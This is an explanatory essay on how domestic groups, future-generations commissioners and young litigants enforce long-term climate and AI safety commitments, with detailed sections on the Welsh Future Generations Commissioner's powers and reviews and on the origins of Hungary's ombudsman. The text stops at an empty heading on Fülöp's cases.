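# Institutions representing future generations as enforcers of climate and AI safety commitments

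## How groups at home enforce international promises, and why future people cannot

Institutions representing future generations are public offices whose holders speak for people not yet born. Hungary, Israel and Wales have each set one up, with powers ranging from commenting on draft laws to investigating public bodies. In several countries, young people have also taken governments to court over climate change, partly for themselves and partly on behalf of future generations. Both developments bear on an older question in international relations, which is what makes governments keep their promises to one another. Some of these promises, on the climate and lately on artificial intelligence (AI), run for decades, and usually nobody outside a country can force its government to keep them. Some political scientists argue that the pressure comes instead from people at home whom a breach would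 hurt. People not yet born may suffer most from a broken long-term promise, but they cannot put pressure on anyone.

The term "future generations" covers only people not yet born. Children alive today are a separate group because they can march, complain and sue, even though they cannot vote.

### Why states keep promises that no other state enforces

No higher authority can force states to obey a treaty. Sceptics about international law, as Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) describe them, consider this a nearly decisive weakness, because powerful states interpret away or ignore rules that conflict with their interests. Yet states continue to sign treaties. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, put the number in effect at about 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties. States would be unlikely to make so many agreements if they meant nothing.

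The usual explanation is that a workable treaty enforces itself, because each party keeps to it for as long as it gains more from continuing than from ending it. A party that cheats can expect the others to stop complying in return (reciprocity) or to trust it less next time (reputation). According to Simmons, this explains stable trade agreements well, along with parts of the laws of war, where an army that breaks the rules risks the same treatment. It works less well for promises whose breach is hard to observe, or for partners who seldom deal with each other. Punishment also burdens the state that carries it out, so every state would rather another did it. For example, a country that answered its neighbour's excess emissions by emitting more would add to its own damage.

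In the chapter *Compliance mechanisms*, the political scientist Xinyuan Dai (2007) points out that even when an international body publishes information on who is complying, other states often do nothing. To explain compliance, she looks inside the country that made the promise. If its government breaks the agreement, some people there gain and others lose, and the losers have a reason to object that foreign governments may not share.

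### Dai's model

Dai (2005), in *Why Comply?*, turned this idea into a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how people act when each has to anticipate the others. The players are a government that wants to stay in office and groups of its citizens. The government has signed an agreement and must decide whether to carry it out, knowing that one group would benefit from compliance and another from a breach.

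The government knows what it has done, but citizens have to infer it from their own experience and from what others tell them, and some groups can do this better than others. At elections, each group rewards or punishes the government based on what it has learned, and the government anticipates this when it chooses its policy. Dai finds that the choice reflects how well informed the groups are and their electoral leverage, which is how much the government needs them to stay in office.

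The following example simplifies Dai's model, using invented figures and leaving out Dai's own equations. Let V be the number of votes a group would switch over the issue, and q the probability that the group finds out what the government did. A breach loses the government about q × V votes among supporters of compliance and wins it about q × V votes among opponents, with different values of q and V for each side. Suppose 600,000 supporters have a 10 per cent chance of finding out, while 100,000 opponents, who lobbied for the breach and are watching for it, have a 90 per cent chance. The government expects to lose 60,000 votes and win 90,000, so it breaks its promise, although supporters outnumber opponents six to one. If an international secretariat then publishes a report that doubles the supporters' chance of finding out to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to 120,000 votes and compliance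 becomes the better choice, even though no other state has acted.

A compliance constituency is a group inside a country that gains when its government keeps an international commitment and can press it to do so. Its leverage, in the wider sense, includes votes and any other means of putting a government at a disadvantage, such as bad publicity, delay or a court order. Through such groups, an international body without any power to punish can still affect what governments do. Simmons reads Dai as requiring both a large group that favours compliance and an agreement that reveals significant new information about the government's record.

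Survey experiments offer some direct evidence that citizens respond to news of a breach. Simmons describes experiments by Michael Tomz in which respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it violated international law. But she warns that survey opinions do not easily translate into electoral pressure, and Dai's argument depends on that step.

Some victims can learn of a breach much more easily than others. Dai's earlier paper on how treaty members monitor one another, *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), distinguishes two things a victim needs to know: that harm has occurred, and who caused it. An exporter whose goods are shut out by a foreign government knows both at once, as does a prisoner beaten by the police. But people exposed to a thinning ozone layer feel nothing at first, and a fisherman with empty nets cannot tell whose fleet took the fish.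 Where victims cannot see the harm or its source, and their own governments are ambivalent about exposing it, campaigning organisations tend to take over the monitoring. Dai notes that they do this imperfectly, because they choose which cases to pursue and look partly for what will make news, since publicity brings them members and therefore income.

### Acid rain in Europe

Dai's main illustration is the European agreement on acid rain, which forms when sulphur from power stations and factories mixes with moisture in the air, often hundreds of miles from the source. In 1985, as Dai recounts in *International Institutions and National Policies* (2007), twenty-one European countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Cutting sulphur was expensive in the short term, and much of the benefit went to other countries, so each government had good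 reason to leave the cuts to others.

There was also no one in a strong position to catch a country that cheated. The monitoring programme measured total pollution and did not verify each country's cuts. The treaty's staff relied on governments' own reports for those and, according to Dai, neither interpreted the reports nor filled in missing figures. Campaigning organisations did some of the checking, and began to look for inconsistencies in the reports from Greece and the Soviet Union. By 1993 most of the countries nevertheless reported that they had met the target, and some reported much deeper cuts.

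If Dai is right, the differences between countries should depend on how strong and well informed the domestic groups that wanted cleaner air were. All the countries had signed the same treaty and were equally unlikely to be punished from abroad, so neither factor can explain why one government went further than another. *International Environmental Agreements and Domestic Politics* (2000) collects other researchers' country studies of why some signatories did more than they had promised on acid rain and others did less.

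Dai calls the acid rain agreement an illustration, and it is weaker as proof. The figures came from the governments whose honesty was in question. A government may also have signed because it already planned to cut sulphur. Simmons finds this problem in almost all studies of what treaties achieve, because countries choose which treaties to join. The agreement does show that widespread reported compliance can occur with almost no enforcement between states, but it doesn't show how much of that compliance was due to voters and campaigners.

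### Opponents mobilise too

Breaking an international commitment harms some groups at home but benefits others. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, concluded that elections make politicians more accountable but don't determine which groups they answer to. If the groups that want a breach have more votes at stake and know more about what the government is doing than those that oppose it, democracy makes a breach more likely.

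In March 2002, for example, the United States imposed tariffs of 30 per cent on imported steel. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization within days. The WTO ruled the tariffs illegal in November 2003, and China, Japan and the European Union then announced that they would retaliate. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, attributes the tariffs to electoral geography. George W. Bush had promised during the 2000 campaign to help the steel industry in Ohio and West Virginia, and his party needed steel-producing states again in the 2002 congressional elections. Voters in those states had reason to reward him for breaking the rules, while the people who paid more for goods made of steel were spread across the country.

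Rickard also tested the idea on democratic members of the world trade system between 1980 and 2003. Governments elected under majority rules or in single-member districts were more likely to break the limits on favours to particular industries than those elected by proportional representation. To explain why, she borrows a calculation showing that the same workers have more electoral weight in a smaller district. An industry with 100 employees makes up a tenth of the electorate in a district of 1,000 voters, but only a thousandth in a district of 100,000.

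Stephen Chaudoin asked what happens when an international body tries to mobilize supporters of compliance. His study of Kenya, *How Contestation Moderates the Effects of International Institutions*, grew out of a working paper that the political science blog Duck of Minerva described in some detail. In his model, an international body decides whether to announce that a government is in breach. Groups for and against compliance then simultaneously choose how much effort to put in, and the government responds to their relative effort. The announcement helps most when the two sides are about equally strong, because dominant supporters of compliance do not need it and very weak ones would lose even with it.

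Kenya's 2013 election fits the pattern. The International Criminal Court had indicted two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over their parts on opposite sides of the violence that followed the 2007 election. The indictments gave the two men a common enemy, and they ran together and won. The charges appear to have lost Kenyatta many votes in regions where he had begun with moderate support. Where his support had been very strong or very weak, his share was close to what earlier polls implied. So international pressure did move some voters in the direction Dai's theory predicts, but it also created the alliance that won despite it. This is one election, and the estimates rest on a comparison with polls.

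A reader of the Duck of Minerva post objected that Chaudoin starts his analysis too late. The reader argued that before a country joins an agreement, defenders of the status quo are already fully organised and its critics are barely organised, so anything that stimulates both sides must help the critics more. The post's author replied that people don't defend a position with full force when nobody is attacking it. The disagreement matters for any office that represents future people, because such an office begins with no organised following. Even a small office will be useful if its opponents are already doing nearly all they can, but if they can do much more, it may provoke a reaction that it cannot match.

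Governments accused of a violation also defend themselves in public by disputing the facts, denying that the law applies or pleading special circumstances. Morse and Pratt argue that the political damage from an alleged violation depends on how well this defence works. Giving the public more information does not always make governments do more. *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics* (Melnick, 2024) presents a model in which leaders invest less in shared goods when an international organisation recommends and publicises contributions than when they are only trying to impress voters at home.

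### Concentrated and diffuse interests

The steelworkers got their tariff even though consumers far outnumber them. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped to secure it, each member has a reason to leave the work to the others. Elinor Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* quotes Olson's claim that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is small, or something compels or rewards taking part.

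In this example, whose numbers are made up, a government is about to break a promise. If it does, 10,000 people will lose 10,000 pounds each, and another 50 million people will lose 2 pounds each. Each group would lose 100 million pounds in total. Joining a campaign to stop the government costs each person 20 pounds in time and money.

If all of the 10,000 join and succeed, they spend 200,000 pounds to save 100 million. Free-riding still tempts them, but joining is worthwhile for any member who believes it raises the chance of success by more than one in 500, since the 20 pounds he would spend is one five-hundredth of the 10,000 pounds he stands to lose. One member could pay the costs of 400 others as well as his own, 8,020 pounds in all, and still come out ahead if the campaign won. Each of the 50 million would spend 20 pounds to save 2, and would refuse even if certain that his own effort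 would decide the outcome. Together they would spend a billion pounds to save 100 million.

The 10,000 are concentrated victims. They are identifiable people who each lose a lot from a breach, so they have reason to organise against it. The interest of the 50 million is diffuse. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A measure that helps many people slightly and burdens a few heavily usually needs what he called an entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of the many for their own reasons.

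Olson's claim, which Ostrom calls the "zero contribution thesis", seems to leave much unexplained, because people do give money to causes from which they personally gain almost nothing. It is also easy to overstate, since Olson did not argue that large groups must always fail. According to Econlib's biography of him, whoever organises them has to find some way of giving people an incentive to join. Olson's dictionary entry, *Collective Action* (2008), describes how small groups do this with selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to members who contribute. The campaigners in Dai's account of environmental treaties had a different incentive, because the publicity made the work worthwhile for them.

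### People who do not exist yet

Suppose the same breach will also cost 100 million people born in the next century 5,000 pounds each. Their total loss is 500 billion pounds, five thousand times the loss of either living group. An economist would discount a loss so far off, perhaps heavily, but these people would have no vote at any discount rate. Each person's stake is much closer to that of the 10,000 than to that of the 50 million, and each would gladly pay 20 pounds to prevent the breach. But they have no money, they will learn of the breach only after it has happened, and no government will need their support to win the election at which the decision matters. In the simplified version of Dai's model, both q and V are zero for them, however much they stand to lose.

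Future people may still benefit when living people object to the same breach for their own reasons. Sulphur killed fish and damaged trees within the lifetimes of the voters who complained about it, and people who fish in those lakes today benefit partly from the efforts of anglers in the 1980s to protect their own fishing. This indirect protection shrinks as the delay between breach and harm grows. Few people today have their own reasons to defend a promise whose benefits arrive mostly after 2100, whereas those who must pay to keep it are alive, know who they are and can lobby the government.

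Proxy institutions and young plaintiffs have emerged as substitutes for the missing victims. A proxy institution is an office or person that speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and Hungary gave the task to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates public bodies and recommends remedies but usually cannot enforce them. Some young plaintiffs ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Most have to show standing, the right to bring a case, which usually requires a personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Young people can at least try to meet that test, since the harm will reach them first.

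Dai's model, the objection from counter-mobilisation and Olson's account of motive suggest what to ask of any such substitute:

- Whose interest drives it? Victims organise because they stand to lose. An official acts from duty, conviction or ambition, and a young claimant may want a remedy that does little for people born in 2150.
- Can it learn of a breach? An office may have a right to see documents or call for evidence, or it may have to read the newspapers like everybody else.
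- Can it make the government pay? A report that ministers can ignore is worth less than a power to delay a bill or a judge's order, unless the report reaches voters who care.
- Can it survive those it criticises? A trade association does not depend on the ministry it attacks for its budget. A public office usually does, and parliament can abolish it.

AI raises the same problem. An AI safety commitment is a promise by a state or a developer to limit severe risks from advanced AI. It may mainly protect people who are not yet born or whom nobody can identify in advance. These people cannot organise against the risks, while the companies that would bear the cost of the promise are few, rich and already well represented.

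## Wales's Future Generations Commissioner

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is an independent official whose job includes acting as a guardian for people not yet born. The Welsh parliament, now called the Senedd, created the post in the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, and the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, took office in 2016. As part of the United Kingdom, Wales does not sign climate treaties itself, although it has its own targets for cutting emissions. The commissioner therefore monitors duties in Welsh law, which are far less specific than a promise to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent.

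### What the Act requires

The Act requires public bodies to "carry out sustainable development". This means improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales, and meeting present needs while leaving future generations able to meet theirs. Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation*, trace the wording to a United Nations commission's 1987 Brundtland report. Wales added culture to the usual economic, social and environmental list.

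Each body must publish well-being objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. The goals are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. In pursuing them, a body has to take account of five "ways of working":

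- Long-term: balancing short-term needs against long-term ones.
- Prevention: acting to stop problems from starting or getting worse.
- Integration: considering how one objective affects the other goals, and the objectives of other bodies.
- Collaboration: working with other organisations, and across its own departments.
- Involvement: bringing in people who have an interest in the goals and who reflect the diversity of the area.

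The Act covered 56 bodies when the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee published *Fit for the Future* (2026), a parliamentary report on the Act's first ten years. They include the Welsh ministers, all 22 local councils and the health boards. Councils, health boards, fire services and the environmental regulator also write joint plans for their areas through 13 local partnerships called Public Services Boards.

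All seven goals would benefit people alive today, which probably helps explain the Act's popularity. It also makes a breach hard to identify. A council that closes a school to save money can say it is making Wales more prosperous, while parents who want to keep the school can appeal to the goal of cohesive communities. The Act doesn't rank the goals or specify how much weight to give someone born in 2100 relative to a child in the classroom now.

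### Appointment, money and powers

The Welsh Government appoints the commissioner and funds the office, although it is also one of the bodies the commissioner monitors. Derek Walker, who previously ran a co-operative development agency, succeeded Howe on 1 March 2023 and will serve until 2030. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that the office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion.

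The commissioner can advise public bodies, carry out research and encourage organisations to work together. A year before each Senedd election, the office has to publish a report on what public bodies should do better. Commissioners can also speak out, as Walker did when he called for a pause on AI data centres. They cannot intervene in planning decisions or use a formal review to overturn a decision that a body has already made, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Meet the Commissioner* page.

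Outside a formal review, the office may struggle to find out what public bodies are doing. They don't have to send the commissioner their objectives, plans or annual reports, and Walker asked the committee for a change in the law to make them do so. He also complained that bodies set and measure their objectives in so many ways that assessing their progress is "impossible".

### How a Section 20 review works

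Section 20 of the Act authorises the commissioner to formally review one or more public bodies. In a Section 20 review, the commissioner investigates how far each body is protecting future generations by taking account of the long-term effects of what it does. The review can cover the body's objectives, its progress towards them and whether it followed the five ways of working. The commissioner chooses the subject and the bodies, but must take into account any relevant examination by their auditor, the Auditor General for Wales.

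During the review, the commissioner can require a body to provide any information he considers relevant, unless another law forbids its release. At the end he must publish a report and send a copy to the Welsh ministers. The report may include recommendations about how the body sets its objectives and what it does to meet them.

Under section 22 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, headed "Duty to follow recommendations", a body that receives a recommendation "must take all reasonable steps to follow the course of action" it sets out, unless the body is "satisfied that there is good reason" not to or "decides on an alternative course of action". The body must publish a response either way. If it does not follow the recommendation, it must also give its reasons and explain what, if anything, it will do instead.

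Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee in November 2025 that public bodies have to take part, supply evidence and respond, but are "not required to deliver on those recommendations". His office, however, states on its website that public bodies have a duty to follow its recommendations.

The Act is stricter than Walker describes, since a body that ignored a recommendation without explanation would be breaking the law. In practice, though, his account is probably more accurate than his website's. The body judges for itself whether its reason for refusing is good, and it doesn't need such a reason if it chooses an alternative. Section 22 sets no deadline and no penalty. A reluctant body mainly risks the embarrassment of explaining itself in public, so the commissioner's leverage depends on whether anybody reads the explanation.

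### Buying goods and services

Howe opened the first Section 20 review on 9 March 2020, after six months of research with Cardiff University. It examined procurement, or how public bodies buy goods, services and building work. In the opening notice, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review of procurement practices within the Welsh public sector* (2020), Howe promised full findings by July. She paused the review because the Covid-19 pandemic was putting extra pressure on public bodies, then resumed it in October and published her report in February 2021. The review covered five councils, a health board, an NHS trust, the National Library and the Welsh Government.

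The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Wales' £6bn of public funds not being spent in the interest of future generations* (2021) reports that these nine bodies spent £6.3 billion a year, but that figure seems to cover the whole Welsh public sector. The Welsh Government gave the same sum as annual procurement spending for Wales, and the Commissioner's *Spotlight on Procurement* (2020) reports that all public bodies together spent over £6 billion, nearly a third of devolved spending.

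Howe found that the Welsh Government had failed to provide clear leadership, and that buyers with too little time and support were focusing on short-term cost. Nobody was consistently monitoring what the spending achieved. One council was building what was due to be Wales's first net-zero-carbon school, but construction firms told the review that clients still often asked for "old new schools" without such benefits.

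The Welsh Government's published reply shows how section 22 works. The government accepted four of Howe's 13 recommendations outright and six in part, and chose an alternative course on the other three. Her main proposal was a national centre of excellence to coordinate procurement and give practical support. The government agreed that coordination and support needed to improve, but set up a "Discovery Exercise" to examine the idea first. Howe also wanted the government's annual report to explain how its purchases and grants served the well-being goals. The government replied that so much detail would distract readers from the report's main purpose, and that a forthcoming bill on social partnership and procurement would require a separate report.

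The government mentioned that bill in its answers to ten of the 13 recommendations. But it was already drafting the legislation in early 2020, before Howe had made any recommendations, and expected it to require public bodies to write procurement strategies. Much of what looks like a response to the review was therefore already planned. The Welsh Government's *Stakeholder Engagement Report* (2024) described significant advances in procurement since the review but found that confidence remained low. By then annual procurement spending had reached about £10.8 billion.

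### The government's own workings

Howe's second review, which began on 31 January 2022, examined how the Welsh Government itself applied the Act. Her staff read government documents and held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others. The Commissioner's *Welcome to the review into how the Welsh Government implements...* reports that officials were proud of the Act but did not always understand in detail how to apply it. Many saw repeated crises and a lack of capacity as obstacles to long-term thinking. The Act's success so far had depended more on committed leaders than on established procedures, which suggests that this success could fade when those leaders moved on.

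This time Howe made only one recommendation: that the government keep improving and publish a plan for doing so, with timescales and annual progress reports. The government produced the Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan, which the commissioner's office helps monitor. The recommendation was easy to accept because it let the government decide most of the plan's contents.

Howe never carried out another review. She told the Senedd committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act, but that reviews were expensive and she had relied on ministers for the extra money. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the same inquiry that it was unclear whether the reviews had led to any change.

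### Project Ynni

Walker announced his first Section 20 review on 15 July 2026, as part of an energy inquiry called Project Ynni. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported that the review would examine how Welsh ministers and public bodies could plan energy policy and infrastructure in the interests of present and future generations. Wales is not on course to reach its target of meeting all its electricity needs from renewable sources by 2035. Many people had also told Walker that communities were getting too little from nearby wind and solar projects.

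The review narrowed after Walker consulted council leaders, community groups, experts and energy developers. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Welcome to the review of energy policy and decision-making in Wales* lists six councils and the four regional partnerships known as Corporate Joint Committees, but not the Welsh ministers. The review will look at how these ten bodies use their land, planning duties, investments and purchasing power to support renewable energy. The office says it lacks the resources to examine every body under the Act in detail.

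Evidence sessions were due to start in November 2026, with a report to follow between April and June 2027. A researcher from the Institute of Welsh Affairs is doing most of the research and analysis, even though the institute had doubted the value of earlier reviews.

### The cancelled motorway

Supporters of the Act often credit it with stopping a new section of the M4, the main motorway across south Wales. The M4 is congested around Newport, and the Welsh Government planned a new 23-kilometre section south of the city at a cost of about 1.4 billion pounds. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape of drainage channels that includes protected wildlife sites. After an 83-day public inquiry, the inspector recommended building it, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the plan in June 2019.

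His decision letter, Drakeford (2019), *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*, gives two reasons. The first is affordability. On 29 April the cabinet had decided that the road's cost and its effect on other investment were unacceptable. Because the road would not be built in the foreseeable future, Drakeford could not justify forcing people to sell their land for it.

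The second reason was the environment, and Drakeford wrote that he would have refused on this ground even if the money had been available. He gave "very significant weight" to the damage to the Gwent Levels and their wildlife, more than the inspector had. He judged that this damage and the road's other disadvantages outweighed its benefits.

The 2015 Act appears near the end of the letter, among other legal duties. Drakeford wrote only that refusing the road would not breach the Act, and that it did not oblige him to approve a scheme nobody was going to build. He did not cite the Act as a reason for refusing.

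The Act could still have influenced him indirectly. He listed the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires, among the things he had considered. Ministers also write such letters with a possible court challenge in mind, and may leave out much of what persuaded them. But the same Act was in force when the same government argued for the road at the inquiry in 2017 and 2018. Between then and the refusal, Wales got a new First Minister and the cabinet changed its mind about the money. The Act may have made it easier for the environmental argument to win, but the letter does not support the stronger claim that the Act stopped the road.

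### The Act in court

Opponents of the motorway had hoped to use the Act in court if ministers approved it. A few months before the decision, a judge cast doubt on whether they could. Parents in the Upper Afan Valley had challenged Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School, arguing that the council had breached the Act because of the closure's effect on the community. Mrs Justice Lambert refused them permission for a judicial review in March 2019.

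According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court refuses permission for challenge to decision by Welsh council to close school*, the council argued that the Act imposes general duties and gives individuals no right to sue. It also argued that it had complied anyway. Lambert agreed on both points. BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* reports that she called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said it applied "to a class rather than individuals", so judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it. The parents' barrister, Rhodri Williams, said a law that individuals could not rely on was "virtually useless".

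Under any law of this kind, a duty to people not yet born can only be owed to a class, because none of them can be identified. If courts enforce only duties owed to individuals, someone else would need an explicit power to sue on behalf of the unborn.

Howe chose not to intervene in the school case. She said she might not agree with all of the judge's reasoning, but that the case was at too early a stage to set a precedent and her resources were limited.

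Stokes and Smyth count three High Court judges, in two cases, who have taken the view that judicial review cannot enforce the Act. They consider this too sweeping, because the Act contains several different duties:

- A body must set and publish objectives. A court could easily tell whether it had done so.
- It must take account of the five ways of working and of ministers' guidance. Courts often enforce duties like this in environmental law, but they check only that the body considered the right things, and usually leave it to decide how much each one matters.
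- It must take all reasonable steps to meet its objectives. A court would intervene only if the body had behaved very unreasonably, although a decision that flatly contradicted its own published plan might qualify.

This reading is plausible, and nothing in the Act excludes the courts. But it would not help a claimant much, because a council that lost on the second point could take the decision again, consider the ways of working properly and reach the same result. Wales Environment Link and others told the Senedd committee in 2025 that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales mentioned failed attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

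### Evidence of effect

Auditor General Adrian Crompton reported on the Act in April 2025. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee quotes his finding that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing longer-term planning and everyday work. But he also found that some bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, and that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He said the health system in particular needed to make more progress. The committee reached much the same view a year later.

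Its witnesses, including Howe, acknowledged that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision. The duty took effect for most large Welsh public bodies at about the same time, so there is no obvious group within Wales to compare them with. Brexit, the pandemic and the rise in living costs then disrupted their plans. Crompton had not assessed whether the Act was value for money, and thought doing so would be difficult or even impossible. The Welsh Government had a researcher design a possible evaluation, but left the decision on whether to carry it out to whoever won the 2026 election.

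The commissioner's office reported in its July 2026 *Cymru Can* briefing for new ministers that 50 public bodies had replied to the 50 recommendations in its 2025 report. They had adopted 22 per cent of the recommendations and accepted another 30 per cent. All 13 Public Services Boards were working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before the report. That is a real change on a long-term problem, although some of the boards might have started anyway. Other successes the office listed, such as 27 bodies supporting paying a higher "real living wage", mainly help people alive now.

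The office had less success in securing funding for prevention. Walker wanted the government to ring-fence this funding and increase it over time, and Crompton suggested other ways to encourage such spending. The government rejected both recommendations. It argued that ring-fencing would reduce public bodies' control over their budgets, and that prevention should influence every decision and could not easily be separated out. The committee did not accept this, and called the failure to build prevention into decisions the most pressing challenge facing the Act. Section 22's duty to take reasonable steps did not apply because Walker made his recommendation in a general report rather than a Section 20 review.

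Few voters know enough about the Act to punish ministers for such a refusal. The committee consulted nearly 350 members of the public and found that most knew little about it. They welcomed its aims once someone had explained them, but many said that public bodies ignored their views on anything important. The Building Communities Trust said that national charities were among the Act's greatest supporters, while most local community groups were largely unaware of it. In Dai's model, a government faces little pressure from people who do not know what it promised. The commissioner could partly make up for the absence of future voters by alerting present ones, but after ten years the people alerted have mostly been professionals.

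### Persuasion or enforcement

Witnesses to the committee's inquiry were fairly evenly divided over whether the commissioner needed stronger powers. The deputy commissioner, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, distinguished three kinds of commissioner in Wales. A promoter encourages and advises. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, defends the rights of a particular group and can usually rely on a declaration of rights. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, sets legal standards and checks whether bodies meet them. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, which Walker called the weakest type. The Act gives future generations no rights for a champion to defend, although a champion might seem a more natural fit for a particular group of people.

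Public Health Wales, the Welsh NHS Confederation, the Vale of Glamorgan council and an official from the environmental regulator preferred the present approach. They feared that under tougher enforcement, public bodies would stop collaborating and do only what the law required. These organisations either answer to the commissioner or represent bodies that do, so they would naturally prefer an adviser to someone who could take them to court.

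That can't explain everyone's view, because Howe and Crompton also supported the emphasis on changing culture, as did Jane Davidson, the former minister who was one of the Act's original proponents. Davidson saw the Act as a constitutional framework and opposed adding individual penalties, though she thought commissioners could use Section 20 more. Two academics warned that a powerful office might not last, citing Israel's commissioner, who could delay legislation and whose post lasted only one term.

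On the other side, Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, argued that advice had been important while public bodies were getting used to their duties, but was no longer enough. Even the Welsh Local Government Association, whose member councils would be among the first to face any stronger enforcement, complained that the Act had no obvious tools for testing whether decisions advanced its goals and no stated consequences if they did not.

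Witnesses suggested an independent process led by an ombudsman, a power for the commissioner to issue directions, and a power to go to court. Howe wanted commissioners to be able to follow up their reviews formally, and to apply to a court if a body didn't do what a review required. Jane Hutt, the Cabinet Secretary responsible for the Act, saw no need for further change to enforcement. She said the government had deliberately chosen not to give people enforceable rights against public bodies. One of her officials admitted that the government had not considered the alternatives witnesses raised.

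The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee worried that too much enforcement would damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies, but also that a lack of accountability would damage public trust. It recommended that the next government strengthen accountability and consider changing the Act so that the commissioner could start legal challenges to decisions "contrary to the principles and goals of the Act".

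This would solve the problem of who may sue, but Lambert found the goals too vague to enforce. A commissioner who challenged a motorway for making Wales less resilient might receive the same answer as the parents in the Afan Valley, unless the Senedd also made the duties more precise. Howe's proposal was narrower and might work better in court, because a judge could compare the body's actions with a specific recommendation and the body's published reply. Legal action would also be expensive for an office that cited its limited resources when it stayed out of the school case.

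Commissioners used to set aside money for years in which they planned a Section 20 review, but Walker told the committee that a change in accounting rules had stopped him from doing this. The committee called the effect on his ability to carry out reviews "unacceptable" and wanted an answer from Hutt before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026. Its other main recommendation was that the government consider transferring the commissioner's appointment and funding to the Senedd by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor. This would make the commissioner more independent, because ministers would no longer set the budget of the person investigating them. It would provide less protection against a hostile majority in the Senedd, which could still cut the budget or repeal the Act.

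### After the 2026 election

Plaid Cymru, which favours Welsh independence, took office after the May 2026 election. Its manifesto had promised to review the Act and work with the commissioner so that the Act delivered "meaningful, measurable change". As the commissioner described it in the July briefing, the pledge includes nothing about legal challenges by the commissioner or appointment by the Senedd.

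The briefing described the review as still to come. Walker said he looked forward to working on it and would ask the new ministers for a fresh response to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November 2026. The committee wanted draft findings from a government review of the Act by June 2027, when Walker is due to finish his report on energy.

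## Hungary's ombudsman for future generations

Hungary's first representative of future generations could go to court, which the Welsh commissioner still cannot do. Parliament created the post in 2007, and Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took it up in May 2008 as an independent ombudsman. On 1 January 2012 a new constitution reduced the role to a deputy's post inside a larger office. The same constitution mentioned future generations for the first time, and the Constitutional Court has since relied on it to rule against parliament in several environmental cases.

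### A campaign with its own shadow ombudsman

Hungary elected its first ombudsmen in 1995 to cover general civil rights, minorities and data protection, and the law allowed parliament to add more. In May 2000 the campaign group Védegylet, or Protect the Future, proposed one for future generations. László Sólyom, the first president of the Constitutional Court, drafted the bill. According to *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021), he thought the holder needed independence, broad powers and the freedom to act without waiting for a complaint. He compared the role to that of a guardian defending a child's rights.

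The political parties showed little interest at first, so in November 2000 Védegylet and other groups set up a committee to act as a "shadow" ombudsman. It took up cases of serious environmental harm, followed the procedures in Sólyom's draft bill and published annual reports. Two attempts to bring the bill before parliament failed. After Sólyom became President of the Republic in 2005, his backing helped to win over the parties. In 2007 MPs approved the post almost unanimously, and in May 2008 they elected Fülöp, whom Sólyom had nominated.

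The office therefore started with a network of local and national groups that understood its purpose, some of which had spent seven years asking for it to be created. Wales's commissioner still lacks such a network after ten years.

### What the commissioner could do

The 2007 law required the commissioner to be an outstanding scholar or to have at least ten years' experience in environmental law. The President nominated the commissioner and two-thirds of parliament had to approve the choice, so an ordinary governing majority could not elect one on its own. The term was six years, and the commissioner answered only to parliament.

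Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, describes the powers that set him apart from the other ombudsmen. Together with the general powers they all shared, they allowed him to:

- take complaints, demand information from public authorities and investigate whether they had violated fundamental rights
- comment on bills and on plans that would affect the quality of life of future generations
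- call on anyone who was illegally polluting or endangering the environment to stop, and on the responsible authority to act
- ask a court to ban the activity, or to order the polluter to prevent or repair the damage, if those steps failed
- ask the Constitutional Court to review a law.

The commissioner could go to court without showing that the pollution had injured him personally, which avoided the problem of standing. But this was mainly a power over polluters, and Fülöp seldom used it. Krajnyák explains that using it seemed to involve him in the work of the environmental authorities. An ombudsman who does a regulator's job will find it harder to judge the regulator independently.

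Despite his title, the commissioner's main legal task was to protect living people's right to a healthy environment. The old constitution did not mention future generations, and the 2007 law mentioned their quality of life only in connection with long-term planning.

### Fülöp's cases

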